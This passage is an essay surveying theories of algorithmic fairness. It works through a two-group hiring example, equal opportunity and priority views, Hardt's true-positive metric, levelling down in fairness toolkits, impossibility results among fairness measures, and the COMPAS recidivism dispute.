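The two-group example tests this. Of its 2,000 applicants, 590 in A and 410 in B would succeed. The table compares three ways of filling 700 places. With perfect prediction, the decision-maker holds a lottery among the 1,000 people who would succeed.

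| What the decision-maker knows | Taken from A | Taken from B | B's selection rate as a share of A's | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a lottery among all applicants) | 350 | 350 | 100% | 350 |
| The three score bands | 500 | 200 | 40% | 560 |
| Exactly who would succeed | 413 | 287 | 69% | 700 |

Replacing a lottery with the score creates a large gap between A and B, as Banks and colleagues would expect. Replacing the score with perfect prediction closes about half of that gap, because 250 of the 410 people in B who would succeed are outside the high band, where the score cannot identify them. Better prediction can therefore widen or narrow a gap, depending on what the new information reveals, but it cannot remove a gap that comes from different base rates. Even with perfect prediction, B's selection rate is less than four-fifths of A's.

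### Before and after the decision

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, bases an argument on that remaining gap. In many American courts, judges deciding whom to jail before trial consult software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Green imagines a version that never makes a mistake. Black defendants reoffend at higher rates than white defendants, which he attributes to past and present discrimination rather than any inherent difference. The perfect tool would therefore label a larger share of Black defendants high risk, and judges would jail more of them. Even without errors, Green argues, the system would punish Black communities for conditions that an unjust society imposed on them.

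Green objects that most fairness methods compare only the inputs and outputs of a single decision, so they cannot address why people's records differ or what happens to people with bad scores. Green calls this approach formal algorithmic fairness and proposes a substantive version with two kinds of reform, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholars Martha Minow and Joseph Fishkin.

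Green's relational response would change the social relations that produce the gap. For college admissions, this means giving Black pupils better schooling and reconsidering which skills count as academic achievement. For pretrial detention, it means expanding education, welfare and affordable housing, all of which researchers have linked to lower crime. If such reforms gave group B the same spread of scores as group A, 1,000 people would be in the high band. A lottery among them for 700 places would apply the same rule to everyone and select about 350 people from each group, with 560 expected successes.

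Green's structural response is to change the consequences of the decision. A college rejection would do less damage in a society with more routes to a comfortable life. Courts could offer high-risk defendants support, or stop jailing people who await trial for minor offences. Green reports that several places have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without seeing more reoffending, though he gives no figures. He also cites research in which detention prevented some crime in the short term but increased it later, with no net effect. If that finding holds generally, jailing fewer people would harm public safety less than people in this debate usually assume.

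Green presents these reforms as a way out of the conflict between fairness metrics, but they provide one only after they have worked. Until then, an employer with 700 places and unequal records still has to choose a rule. The employer can't rebuild the schools, but it can decide what happens to rejected applicants, perhaps by offering them training and a second attempt. Green accepts that many of the reforms won't be achievable soon and suggests pursuing them piecemeal. Many supporters of equal treatment would also back better schools, but they disagree with Green about whether it is fair to keep using the score in the meantime.

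### Obligations for the builder and the user

All three positions require the builder to test results by group, preferably before anyone uses the system. Massachusetts accused the student lender Earnest Operations of using AI that disadvantaged Black and Hispanic borrowers, and of failing to test its models for disparate impact. Earnest agreed to test them in a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025.

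If a test finds a gap, the developer has to look for an alternative model with a smaller one. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights argues that such a model will often exist, because developers can almost always build several models that predict about equally well. They can reweight inputs, correct the training data or change the settings that control how a model learns, then compare the gaps.

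The harder question is how much accuracy a company should give up. Upstart, a company that uses AI to make student loans, appointed a civil rights law firm to monitor its lending. The monitor found no proxies for race in the model, but Upstart was approving Black applicants at lower rates, and the monitor identified versions of the model with smaller gaps. Upstart refused to adopt them because they were less accurate at predicting which borrowers would default or repay early. The monitor thought the loss of accuracy was "so small as to not be meaningful" in practice and believed the law required the change. The Office of Legal Counsel would side with Upstart. Under the monitor's reasoning, an employer in the two-group example might have to accept a score with 555 expected successes instead of 560 if that score raised B's places from 200 to 250.

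Any gap that remains needs a justification tied to the purpose of the system, such as performance in the job. Companies will usually cite accuracy. Banks et al. warn that courts will have to weigh accuracy against several gaps at once, in selection rates, error rates and what a score means, and that existing law gives them little guidance.

Sometimes it is best not to build a system. Green says a builder should first ask whether the gaps in the data reflect a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, the usual fairness metrics are good enough. Otherwise, the builder should work out which reforms are needed and only then ask whether software would help. Software may help in a different role, as in several American states that use algorithms to speed up the clearing of old criminal records, which probably benefits poor and minority residents most.

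Green's evidence on courts also gives some reason to doubt that buying a tool will bring reform. Risk scores have not increased pretrial releases as much as their supporters hoped, largely because judges responded to them in harsh and racially biased ways. But the same evidence also weakens the case for simply handing decisions back to people. The Leadership Conference accepts that a tool that accurately measures skills may be better than a recruiter who relies on stereotypes or favours acquaintances.

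### Individuals and group averages

Critics say that all this makes individuals answer for averages, like the 150 high-band applicants from A who lose their places under demographic parity.

Zatz (2017), in *Disparate Impact and the Unity of Equality Law*, offers a partial reply by treating group figures as statistical proof of harm to individuals. If B had the same spread of scores as A, 500 of its members would be in the high band instead of 200. On this reasoning, about 300 people in B have lost a high score because of how society treats their group, although nobody can say which 300. They have individual grievances just as much as the 150 do. The argument works only if society's treatment of B caused the difference. It also doesn't explain why those 150 applicants should bear the burden, or ensure that the 300 will be the ones who benefit.

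The objection is much weaker against the search for an alternative score. A new score applies to everyone, and an applicant who would have done better under the old one had no right to it, since the employer could have chosen either from the start. The objection is stronger when people have already relied on the old score, as in New Haven, which threw out its firefighters' promotion exam after many of them had spent months preparing for it. Changing a score before anyone applies avoids this problem.

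Primus (2018), in *Second Redemption, Third Reconstruction*, is sympathetic to Fiss but takes the appeal of individualism seriously, because people reasonably want to be judged by their own characteristics. Primus finds this ideal in *Sesame Street*, the American children's programme, where race makes no difference to anyone's life. But nobody on *Sesame Street* has worse schools or medical care than the neighbours, or inherits a disadvantage from parents. Primus concludes that individual treatment is a real value but cannot be the only one in a society with unjust hierarchies. I think that is right, but it leaves open how much weight that value should have when 150 particular people stand to lose.

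### Which groups count, and for how long

A theory of group harm also needs a list of groups. Aleinikoff, in *First Class*, reports that Fiss's critics ask about elderly people, disabled people, gay people and the poor. Aleinikoff also warns that a broad reading would confuse ordinary disadvantage with caste. The philosopher Iris Marion Young, in *Status Inequality and Social Groups*, agrees with Fiss that unequal status harms groups, but thinks he treats groups too much like natural objects.

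Primus replies that individualists need a list as well. Every government classifies people, for instance by barring children from driving. The idea of treating individuals equally cannot alone explain why classifying people by race or sex should raise legal concern when classifying them by the first letter of their surname should not. A theory of hierarchy can, because race and sex mark unjust rankings in society and surname initials do not. This answers the clearest cases well but does not settle the disputed ones.

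AI may create more of these groups. Banks and colleagues point out that a model can sort people by combinations of hundreds of features, producing groups that no legislature has named and that perhaps nobody notices until their members have been harmed. Some of these groups will closely match a racial group. Banks and colleagues leave open whether the law should be concerned with the others at all.

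Even when people agree on the group, they may disagree about what lowers its standing. Driver shows that opponents of affirmative action have long used anti-subordination arguments themselves. In 1974 Justice Douglas wrote that racial preferences put "a stamp of inferiority" on the students they were meant to help, and Derrick Bell, a prominent Black legal scholar, expressed a similar worry in 1979. Fiss replied that a policy that truly damaged the status of Black people would be invalid, but he doubted anyone believed law school preferences did so. Driver rightly thinks this dismisses the worry too quickly. In the 700-place example, a fifth of those selected from each group fail under a single cut-off. Under parity the share rises to a third in B and stays at a fifth in A. Colleagues who notice the difference might think less of B, but they might equally respect B more for having 350 members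 in the job instead of 200. We would need evidence as well as the theory to know which effect is stronger.

Supporters also disagree about when the work is finished. Under parity, an employer is done when the selection rates match, but must match them again in every round of hiring. Those who treat a gap as a warning would let the employer stop once it has justified the score and no equally good alternative remains, even if the gap is still large. For Fiss, the duty lasts as long as the group is subordinated. Green concedes that people will dispute what counts as proof of a hierarchy, and wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant say. Opponents will object that this lets interested parties judge their own case, but an employer who decides that no hierarchy exists is also judging its own case. An employer can use its own records to check selection rates and compare alternative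 scores, but not to find out whether B's place in society has changed.

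## Equal opportunity and priority to the worst off

Many philosophers think fairness requires more than applying one blind rule to everyone, but does not require equal results. Some accept unequal results if people had fair chances before the competition began. Others focus on how badly off people are, and do not think a gap between groups matters in itself. Computer scientists have turned versions of both ideas into formulas that a developer can apply to a score.

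### Rawls and fair chances

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* retells a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams about a society that gives great prestige to its warriors. It once recruited them only from rich families but now holds an open contest of physical strength. The rich still win every place, because other families cannot afford enough food for their children to grow strong. Unlike Duke Power's diploma requirement, the contest measures something the job needs, but the poor never had a realistic chance of winning it.

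The American philosopher John Rawls addressed this problem with a principle he called fair equality of opportunity. It requires that every position be open to all applicants on merit, and that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have "the same prospects of success" whatever social class they come from. Under this principle, the state in Williams's story would have to make sure that poor children ate properly. If rich schools taught sword-fighting, it would have to offer lessons in poor schools too, and if rich parents hired private tutors, it might have to intervene again.

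The principle is hard to apply to a score, because talent and willingness to work both depend partly on upbringing. An employer who compares applicants by their developed abilities preserves the advantages of class, but has no record of native talent to compare instead. Critics add that Rawls wrote mainly about class, whereas race and sex can hold people back in other ways, for instance when teachers steer some children into worse lessons. Rawls conceded that a society can carry out the principle only imperfectly as long as families exist, because parents give their children different starts.

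If groups A and B had the same spread of native talent and ambition, the gap between A's 500 high scorers and B's 200 would show that B's members had not had a fair chance. A follower of Rawls could still oppose lowering the cut-off for B, because the first part of the principle favours the best-qualified applicants. They could keep the single cut-off and ask the state for better schools.

### Circumstance and choice

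Rawls's principle lets naturally talented people do better than others. Luck egalitarians object that people choose neither their talents nor their parents, and hold that only people's responsible choices should leave some better off than others. Ronald Dworkin published the first major theory of this kind in 1981, though he rejected the label. In 1989 Richard Arneson argued for equal opportunity for welfare, and G. A. Cohen for equal access to advantage. Cohen preferred "access" to "opportunity" because a person may be free to become a professional athlete and still lack the body for it.

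A developer who took this view would have to sort every input into circumstances, such as parents' income, and choices, such as taking an optional course. Many inputs mix the two. For example, a gap in employment may follow from a decision to travel or from a parent's illness, and the record looks the same in both cases. Green also describes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's dilemma, in which a society that refuses to help disadvantaged people blames them for their misfortune, but one that gives them special help may mark them as inferior.

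The economist John Roemer proposed a way to separate circumstance from choice without examining each decision. In *Equality of Opportunity*, Roemer and Trannoy describe the aim as making outcomes depend only on factors for which people are responsible. Roemer sorts people into types that share the same circumstances. He then measures effort by a person's rank within their own type, because nobody is responsible for how much effort is usual among people of their background.

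*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference between Rawls and Roemer with four job applicants. Sex counts as a circumstance and years of education as effort. Alice and Bob have five years each, Anna has three and Ben has seven. On Rawls's view, Alice and Bob should have the same prospects. On Roemer's, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, because she is the better educated woman and he is the better educated man. Bob may then end up with a worse job than Alice, although they have the same education.

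If A and B are the types and the score measures effort, Roemer's method gives the 700 places to the top 35 per cent of each group. Each group gets 350 places, the same split as under demographic parity. Roemer's argument for this split is better than a simple preference for equal numbers, but it works only if circumstances explain the whole difference between the groups' scores.

Roemer's method also allows finer types. An employer who sorted applicants by family income as well as by group would compare a poor applicant from A with other poor applicants from A. This partly answers the complaint that demographic parity can favour comfortable members of B over poor members of A. Finer types require more personal data, however, and leave fewer people in each type. Roemer would have each society decide democratically which circumstances count.

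### Equal true-positive rates

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave computer scientists a much simpler test. Among people who would succeed, the system should select the same share of each group:

P(selected | would succeed, group A) = P(selected | would succeed, group B)

Each side of the equation is a true-positive rate. A stricter version, equalised odds, also requires equal false-positive rates, so that people who would fail have the same chance of selection in each group. Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity partly because, whenever base rates differ, it rules out even a perfect predictor, which their own test always permits.

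In the two-group example with 700 places, suppose that the decision-maker takes x people from A, all from its high band. Their expected successes are 0.8x. The other 700 − x places go to B, whose 200 high scorers come first, for 160 expected successes. The remaining 500 − x places go to B's middle band, where half succeed. B's total is therefore 160 + 0.5(500 − x), or 410 − 0.5x. A has 590 people who would succeed and B has 410, so the true-positive rates are equal when

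0.8x / 590 = (410 − 0.5x) / 410

The solution is about 388 people from A and 312 from B. Those from A yield about 310 successes and those from B about 216, for a total of about 526.

| Rule for 700 places | Taken from A | Taken from B | True-positive rate, A | True-positive rate, B | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 500 | 200 | 68% | 39% | 560 |
| Equal true-positive rates | 388 | 312 | 53% | 53% | 526 |
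| Equal selection rates | 350 | 350 | 47% | 57% | 515 |

Under a single cut-off, people who would succeed are much less likely to get a place if they are in B than if they are in A, because most people in B who would succeed are outside the high band. Demographic parity overcorrects by this standard, since it gives people who would succeed a better chance if they are in B.

Equalising true-positive rates still means treating people with the same score differently. Every high scorer in B gets a place, but only 388 of the 500 in A do. The other 112 have the same complaint as the 150 who lose out under demographic parity. Equalising the rates also usually requires a separate cut-off for each group, which American law forbids for employment tests.

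Hardt and colleagues tested several rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for Asian, white, Hispanic and Black borrowers. They counted borrowers as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account within 18 to 24 months, and assumed a hypothetical lender profits when at least 82 per cent of borrowers avoid default. The table shows the lender's profit as a share of what it could earn with the most profitable cut-off for each race.

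| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal true-positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one cut-off for all groups, Black borrowers who would not default had a much harder time getting a loan than white or Asian ones. Demographic parity reversed the pattern. Equal true-positive rates cost the lender less than a quarter of what demographic parity did. In the two-group example, they lost 34 successes, about three-quarters of the 45 lost under demographic parity, so the saving evidently depends on the data. Hardt and colleagues chose a broad measure of default to make the rules easier to tell apart, while the chance of default on a single new loan was only about 2 per cent. Their figures can therefore be used to rank the rules for one imaginary lender, but not to estimate what a real one would lose.

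Their better argument is about incentives. Lenders often predict less accurately for minorities, and under a single cut-off the creditworthy members of those groups bear the consequences of the lender's errors. If the lender must approve the same share of creditworthy people in every group, it loses profit until it predicts better. In the two-group example, perfect prediction would remove that loss. B would have fewer places (287 instead of 312) but more successes (287 instead of 216).

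The test takes the record of who succeeds as given, and it cannot show why a score differs between groups. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases with identical statistics. In the first, the score relies on a trait such as the language a person speaks at home, which doesn't help predict repayment once the person's group is known. In the second, it relies on income, which affects repayment directly. Most people would judge these scores differently, but no test that uses only scores, groups and results can tell them apart. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend their measure for finding possible problems, not for certifying that a system is fair.

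According to Ferrara's *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), auditors commonly compute a single figure, such as the gap in true-positive rates, and compare it with a fixed threshold. In small groups that figure may be mostly noise. If an audit includes only ten people from group B who would succeed, selecting one more of them raises the group's true-positive rate by ten percentage points. Ferrara recommends a statistical test that accounts for group size and can be inconclusive when there is too little data.

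### The moral assumptions behind the metrics

Heidari and colleagues connected these formulas to the theories of opportunity. They distinguished the actual utility, a, which is the benefit a person receives from a system, from the effort-based utility, d, which is the benefit the person deserves based on factors they can rightly be held responsible for. The difference, u = a − d, is the advantage or disadvantage that results from the system's errors. Equal opportunity then means that equally deserving people face the same distribution of u, whatever their group.

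The choice of what to substitute for a and d determines the metric. The fourth metric in the table, predictive value parity, is related to calibration but weaker.

| Metric | Requirement | Moral assumption | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Equal selection rates | Everyone deserves the same result | Rawls |
| Equalised odds | Equal true-positive and false-positive rates | People with the same true outcome are equally deserving | Rawls |
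| Equal accuracy | Equal rates of error | Everyone deserves the same, and all errors matter alike | Rawls |
| Predictive value parity | A prediction is right equally often in each group | People with the same prediction are equally deserving | Luck egalitarianism |

Equal true-positive rates are one half of equalised odds and need the same demanding assumption about people who would succeed. If B's members default more often partly because earlier lenders refused them cheap credit, few people would say they deserve the consequences. Equal accuracy is the hardest to defend, since it treats overpaying an employee the same as underpaying one.

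Heidari and colleagues use the example of drunk drivers to explain how a prediction could be a basis for judging what people deserve. The law punishes these drivers alike for the risk they take, although only some of them crash and mostly luck determines which ones do. This reasoning suits a risk that people choose to run, but it is much less convincing for a tenant or a job applicant whose score reflects a parent's address.

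Predictive value parity also fits Roemer less well than the table suggests. When a system only selects or rejects, Heidari and colleagues treat everyone selected as having the same rank. But under a single cut-off, the selected applicants are the top 50 per cent of A and the top 20 per cent of B, and Roemer would not call those ranks equal. His method gives each group 350 places when applied to the full score. Two people who call themselves luck egalitarians can therefore ask a developer for quite different systems.

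The mapping is still useful because it means that whoever picks a metric must defend a claim about what people deserve. Heidari and colleagues point out that some metrics that conflict mathematically also rest on conflicting moral assumptions, so there is often no reason to want both in the same setting. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) would consider demographic parity where past records are probably prejudiced and nobody agrees on who truly qualified, as in hiring, and equal true-positive rates where the truth is clear and the main harm comes from missing a case, as in cancer screening.

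### The levelling-down objection

All these metrics compare one group with another. In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit questioned whether such comparisons matter in themselves. Suppose the decision-maker in the two-group example selects 200 people from each group and leaves 300 places empty. Both selection rates are now 20 per cent. Compared with a single cut-off for both groups, A loses 300 places, B gains none, and expected successes fall from 560 to 320.

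Hardly anyone would recommend this change. But a person who thinks inequality is bad in itself, a view Parfit called telic egalitarianism, must say that the change is an improvement in at least one respect. Parfit found that hard to believe, since the change is better for nobody. Arneson (2014) notes that luck egalitarians face the same difficulty if they hold that it is bad for some to be worse off than others through no fault of their own.

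Parfit described an alternative, the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Prioritarians care about how badly off a person is in absolute terms, not how far that person is behind others. Parfit discussed Thomas Nagel's case of a parent who can help one of two children. The first child would gain more, but the second is worse off. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the second, and treated this as a reason for equality. A prioritarian agrees that the second child should come first, but would consider that child's need just as urgent if the first child did not exist. A prioritarian sees nothing good in leaving places empty, because doing so benefits no one.

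Rawls gave the worst off even more weight. His difference principle allows inequalities only when they benefit the worst-off position as much as possible. Economists call this kind of rule max-min, because it maximises the minimum. Heidari and colleagues propose a version for software, in which the developer maximises the average utility of the worst-off group while keeping prediction errors below a limit.

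The best allocation under such a rule depends heavily on how much a place is worth to the person who gets it. Suppose that a success is worth one unit and a failure does no harm. In the two-group example, the max-min rule would take about 315 people from A and 385 from B, with about 252 expected successes in each group. B would get more places than under demographic parity. Suppose instead that a failure harms a person as much as a success benefits them, as a loan default might. A middle-band applicant is equally likely to succeed or fail, so a place is worth nothing to them on average. Giving B more than its 200 high-band places no longer helps B, and the best choice is the single cut-off, which takes 500 people from A and 200 from B.

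Fairness metrics that count only selections miss this difference. Heidari and colleagues showed how much it can matter by training a model to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities. When they made the model even out its errors between mostly white neighbourhoods and the rest, the gap in errors nearly vanished, but the disadvantaged group's average utility was far lower than under their max-min method. They made up the utility functions, so the experiment shows that closing a gap can hurt the people it should help, but it is little evidence of how often that happens.

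The priority view also applies to individuals. If the worst-off applicant is in group A, that person has the strongest claim, even if group B is poorer on average.

### Levelling down by software

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that fairness software often levels down without anyone intending it. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer first changes some uncertain Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", which catches more cancers but causes more unnecessary check-ups. If a gap remains when further changes would produce too many false alarms, the developer can still close it by changing some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". More cancers in white patients then go untreated, and no Black patient is better off.

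A developer would probably never do that deliberately, but an optimisation program can. A parity requirement constrains the gap between two groups' rates but not their level, so a system that selects nobody satisfies demographic parity as well as one that selects everybody. The program picks the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Reversing the least confident predictions changes a group's rate with the smallest loss of accuracy, and both groups contain some of those. The program therefore raises one group's rate and lowers the other's until they meet, because raising only the lower rate would mean overturning more confident predictions.

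Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In Fairlearn they enforced equal selection rates, equal true-positive rates and equal true-negative rates in turn. Each time, the rate improved for the disadvantaged sex and worsened for the other. An IBM method did the same on German credit data. They also cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods reduced the average true-positive rate of every group. Standard reports give only the gap between groups, so readers need each group's own rate to see which groups lost.

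The disadvantaged group gained in the toolkit results, so they are not levelling down in Parfit's sense. Mittelstadt and colleagues object that the other group's loss was unnecessary. To show this, they raised women's selection rate on the Fairlearn data to the level it had reached under ordinary parity and left men's rate unchanged, but this increased the total number of people selected. A hospital can order more scans if it finds the money, but an employer with 700 places cannot create more by changing a setting, so every extra place for B has to come from A. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that a fair distribution of scarce goods may require taking something from an advantaged group. Their criticism is therefore much stronger for medical diagnosis than for hiring.

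### Minimum standards

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints as an alternative to parity. The developer sets a level that every group must reach, such as a true-positive rate of 50 per cent, and then looks for the most accurate model that meets it. Making the better-off group worse off does not help satisfy the constraint, so there is no reason to do it unless the worse-off group gains.

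With 700 places and a minimum true-positive rate of 50 per cent, the employer needs 205 expected successes from B. B's 200 high scorers provide 160, and 90 people from its middle band provide the other 45. The employer therefore takes 290 people from B and 410 from A, for a total of 533 expected successes. That is seven more than under equal true-positive rates, but A's true-positive rate is still higher than B's, at 56 per cent against 50.

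The idea resembles sufficientarianism, the view that everyone should have enough and that inequalities above that level do not matter. Both have the weakness that someone must decide how much is enough, and a company can choose a standard so low that it changes nothing. A minimum of 39 per cent, for example, would leave the single cut-off in place. Mittelstadt and colleagues see the need to argue about the level as an advantage because people would have to discuss the harm openly. That seems right if the people at risk take part, but less so if the vendor decides alone.

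### Egalitarian replies

Most egalitarians also care about welfare, so they can agree that leaving 300 places empty makes things worse overall. Parfit (2012) did not think this was enough, because he found it implausible that leaving the places empty would be better in any way, even if the overall verdict is right.

Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, argues that the objection can be resisted. Its weakest premise is that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. Many people think it bad if a murderer lives more happily than a saint, even when the murderer's happiness makes nobody else worse off. If fairness can matter there without benefiting anyone, it might matter in the same way for equality. Whoever rejects the premise can comfortably accept Parfit's conclusion that levelling down is better in one respect, because that improvement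 may be tiny compared with the harm.

Other egalitarians object to inequality when it is unjust, which depends on how somebody brought it about. Parfit called this view deontic egalitarianism, and it does not include the claim he attacked. Most complaints of discrimination are objections of this kind. Rejected applicants who say that an employer used an arbitrary test need not think it would be better if nobody got the job.

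Relational egalitarians, who care about equality because of how people relate to one another, have their own objection to levelling down. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, and the Supreme Court allowed this in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). Black and white residents were now treated equally, because neither had public pools to use. A prioritarian can object that everyone lost the chance to swim. A relational egalitarian would add that the city had told Black residents it would rather have no pools than integrated ones.

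Withholding a benefit from everyone can also express support for the disadvantaged group. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while a court considered whether same-sex couples could marry. The county meant this to be temporary, and gay and lesbian residents understood it as a gesture of support. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly hold back a model's accuracy for the majority until the company improves it for everyone else.

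They doubt that this justifies much levelling down in practice, because a protest needs a purpose and an audience, and developers usually don't know that their software has made anyone worse off. They would still let auditors measure gaps between groups as a warning that a system may be harming someone, but they object to developers making a smaller gap the goal when choosing a model.

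## Whether one system can satisfy both demands

When base rates differ between groups, a system can almost never combine a score that means the same in every group, one cut-off for everyone, and similar results for each group. The size of the conflict varies a great deal, however, and in some programmes a developer can close a large gap in results between groups while sacrificing almost nothing.

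### Why the measures conflict

Suppose that a group has N members and a base rate of p, so that p × N of them would succeed. If the system's true-positive rate is TPR, it selects p × TPR × N people who succeed. The system's precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of all selected people who succeed. For each success among them there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV failures. Dividing the selected failures by the (1 − p) × N people in the group who would fail gives the false-positive rate, FPR:

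FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, drew the consequence. If two groups have different base rates and the system has the same precision in both, their true-positive and false-positive rates cannot both match. With 700 places and a single cut-off, the two-group example gives these figures:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, p | 59% | 41% |
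| p/(1 − p) | 1.44 | 0.69 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV, with PPV at 80% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| True-positive rate | 68% | 39% |
| False-positive rate | 24% | 7% |

People who would fail are more than three times as likely to get a place if they are in A than if they are in B. Part of this gap comes from A's higher true-positive rate. But even if the employer equalised the true-positive rates and kept precision at 80 per cent in both groups, A's false-positive rate would still be about twice B's, because 1.44 is about twice 0.69.

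There are two exceptions. If the base rates are equal, the first term is the same for both groups. If prediction is perfect, the system selects nobody who would fail, and both false-positive rates are zero. Equal base rates make equal error rates possible but don't guarantee them. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, simulated two groups of defendants with the same average risk but more very risky people in one of them. A single cut-off detained more of that group and produced a higher false-positive rate in it.

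Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a cut-off. They asked for calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who would succeed, and the same average score in both groups for people who would fail. Call those two averages y and x. In a calibrated group the overall average score equals the base rate, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to

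x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If the base rate p differs between the groups but the average scores of people who would fail (x) and people who would succeed (y) do not, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. In the two-group example, people who would succeed average 68 per cent in group A and 54 per cent in group B, while people who would fail average 46 per cent and 32 per cent. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a panel of human experts as well as to software.

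Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate, TPR is its true positive rate and FPR is its false positive rate. If two groups have different base rates but the same error rates, their selection rates can match only when TPR equals FPR, meaning that people who would succeed are no more likely to be selected than people who would fail. Only a score no more useful than a lottery meets that condition. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), every pair among demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration conflicts when base rates differ. It also shows that a developer cannot avoid the conflict by removing all information about group membership from the inputs, both overall and among people with the same outcome, because the remaining inputs could not predict the outcome.

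Some researchers define equal treatment so strictly that it includes equal outcomes. Ferrara points out that a model can select two groups at the same rate while favouring group B on one input and penalising it on another. The proposed test lists how much each input contributed to each person's score, then trains a second model to guess the person's group from that list. If the second model guesses better than chance, the first model fails. Because the contributions add up to the score, a model can pass only if its scores are distributed the same way in both groups, and any single cut-off will then select them at equal rates. The score in the two-group example would fail, although it applies one formula to everyone. This definition removes the conflict by giving up most of what people like Hayek meant by equal treatment.

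### The dispute over COMPAS

Chouldechova was trying to explain a public dispute about American courts. In 2016 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. A high score counts against a defendant, and a false positive is a defendant who scores high but does not reoffend.

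In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters matched the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 to criminal records by name and date of birth, then looked for new offences within two years. They treated any score of 5 or more as higher risk. Their counts cover 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
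| Had a higher-risk label | 59% | 35% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a higher-risk label | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low-risk label | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a higher-risk label, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk label. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the label was about equally reliable for both races, as the last row of the table shows. Academic critics added that the individual scores were calibrated. Among defendants who scored 7, for example, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that 60 per cent of white and 61 per cent of Black defendants reoffended.

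Both sides were right about the numbers. Putting ProPublica's counts into Chouldechova's formula gives false-positive rates of 45 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants. The difference in base rates alone would make the Black rate 1.6 times the white rate. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, which multiplies that ratio by 1.4. Its slightly better precision for Black defendants then reduces the ratio by about 15 per cent, to 1.9.

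*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found that ProPublica had made a mistake in assembling its data, inflating the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake also affects the precision figures, but has little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates at the centre of the complaint.

The two sides were answering different questions. A judge who sees a higher-risk label wants to know how many people with that label reoffend, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of getting the label anyway. In its answer to Northpointe, ProPublica argued that the company had considered only the judges who use the product, and that the product looks very different to the people it misclassifies. Chouldechova calculated that if a higher-risk label added 100 days in jail, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend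 an average of 21 more days in jail than white defendants who would not have.

Supporters of equal treatment will mostly side with Northpointe, because people with the same score had about the same risk and could get the same decision. But an official can deliberately discriminate even with calibrated scores and a single cut-off. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In the example, 20 per cent of defendants of each race reoffend, and the official detains anyone scored above 30 per cent. The official uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent, but ignores white defendants' arrests and scores them all at 20 per cent. The scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same for everyone, yet the official detains only Black defendants.

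COMPAS also shows that a single formula can fail its own test, that equal ratings should mean equal risk, for a group whose treatment was not in dispute. Women with a high-risk rating reoffended at a rate of 47.5 per cent, compared with 61.2 per cent for men with the same rating. A judge who read the rating the same way for both would have overestimated the danger from women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

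The right measure therefore depends on what the score is used to decide. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends equal false-positive rates for detention, where a false positive jails someone who would have done no harm. It suggests equal false-negative rates for a screening test that only triggers a second look, and calibration for a medical score that a doctor compares with a single threshold. I find this persuasive as a starting point, but the detention rule also affects victims of crimes committed by people the court releases.

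### What parity costs

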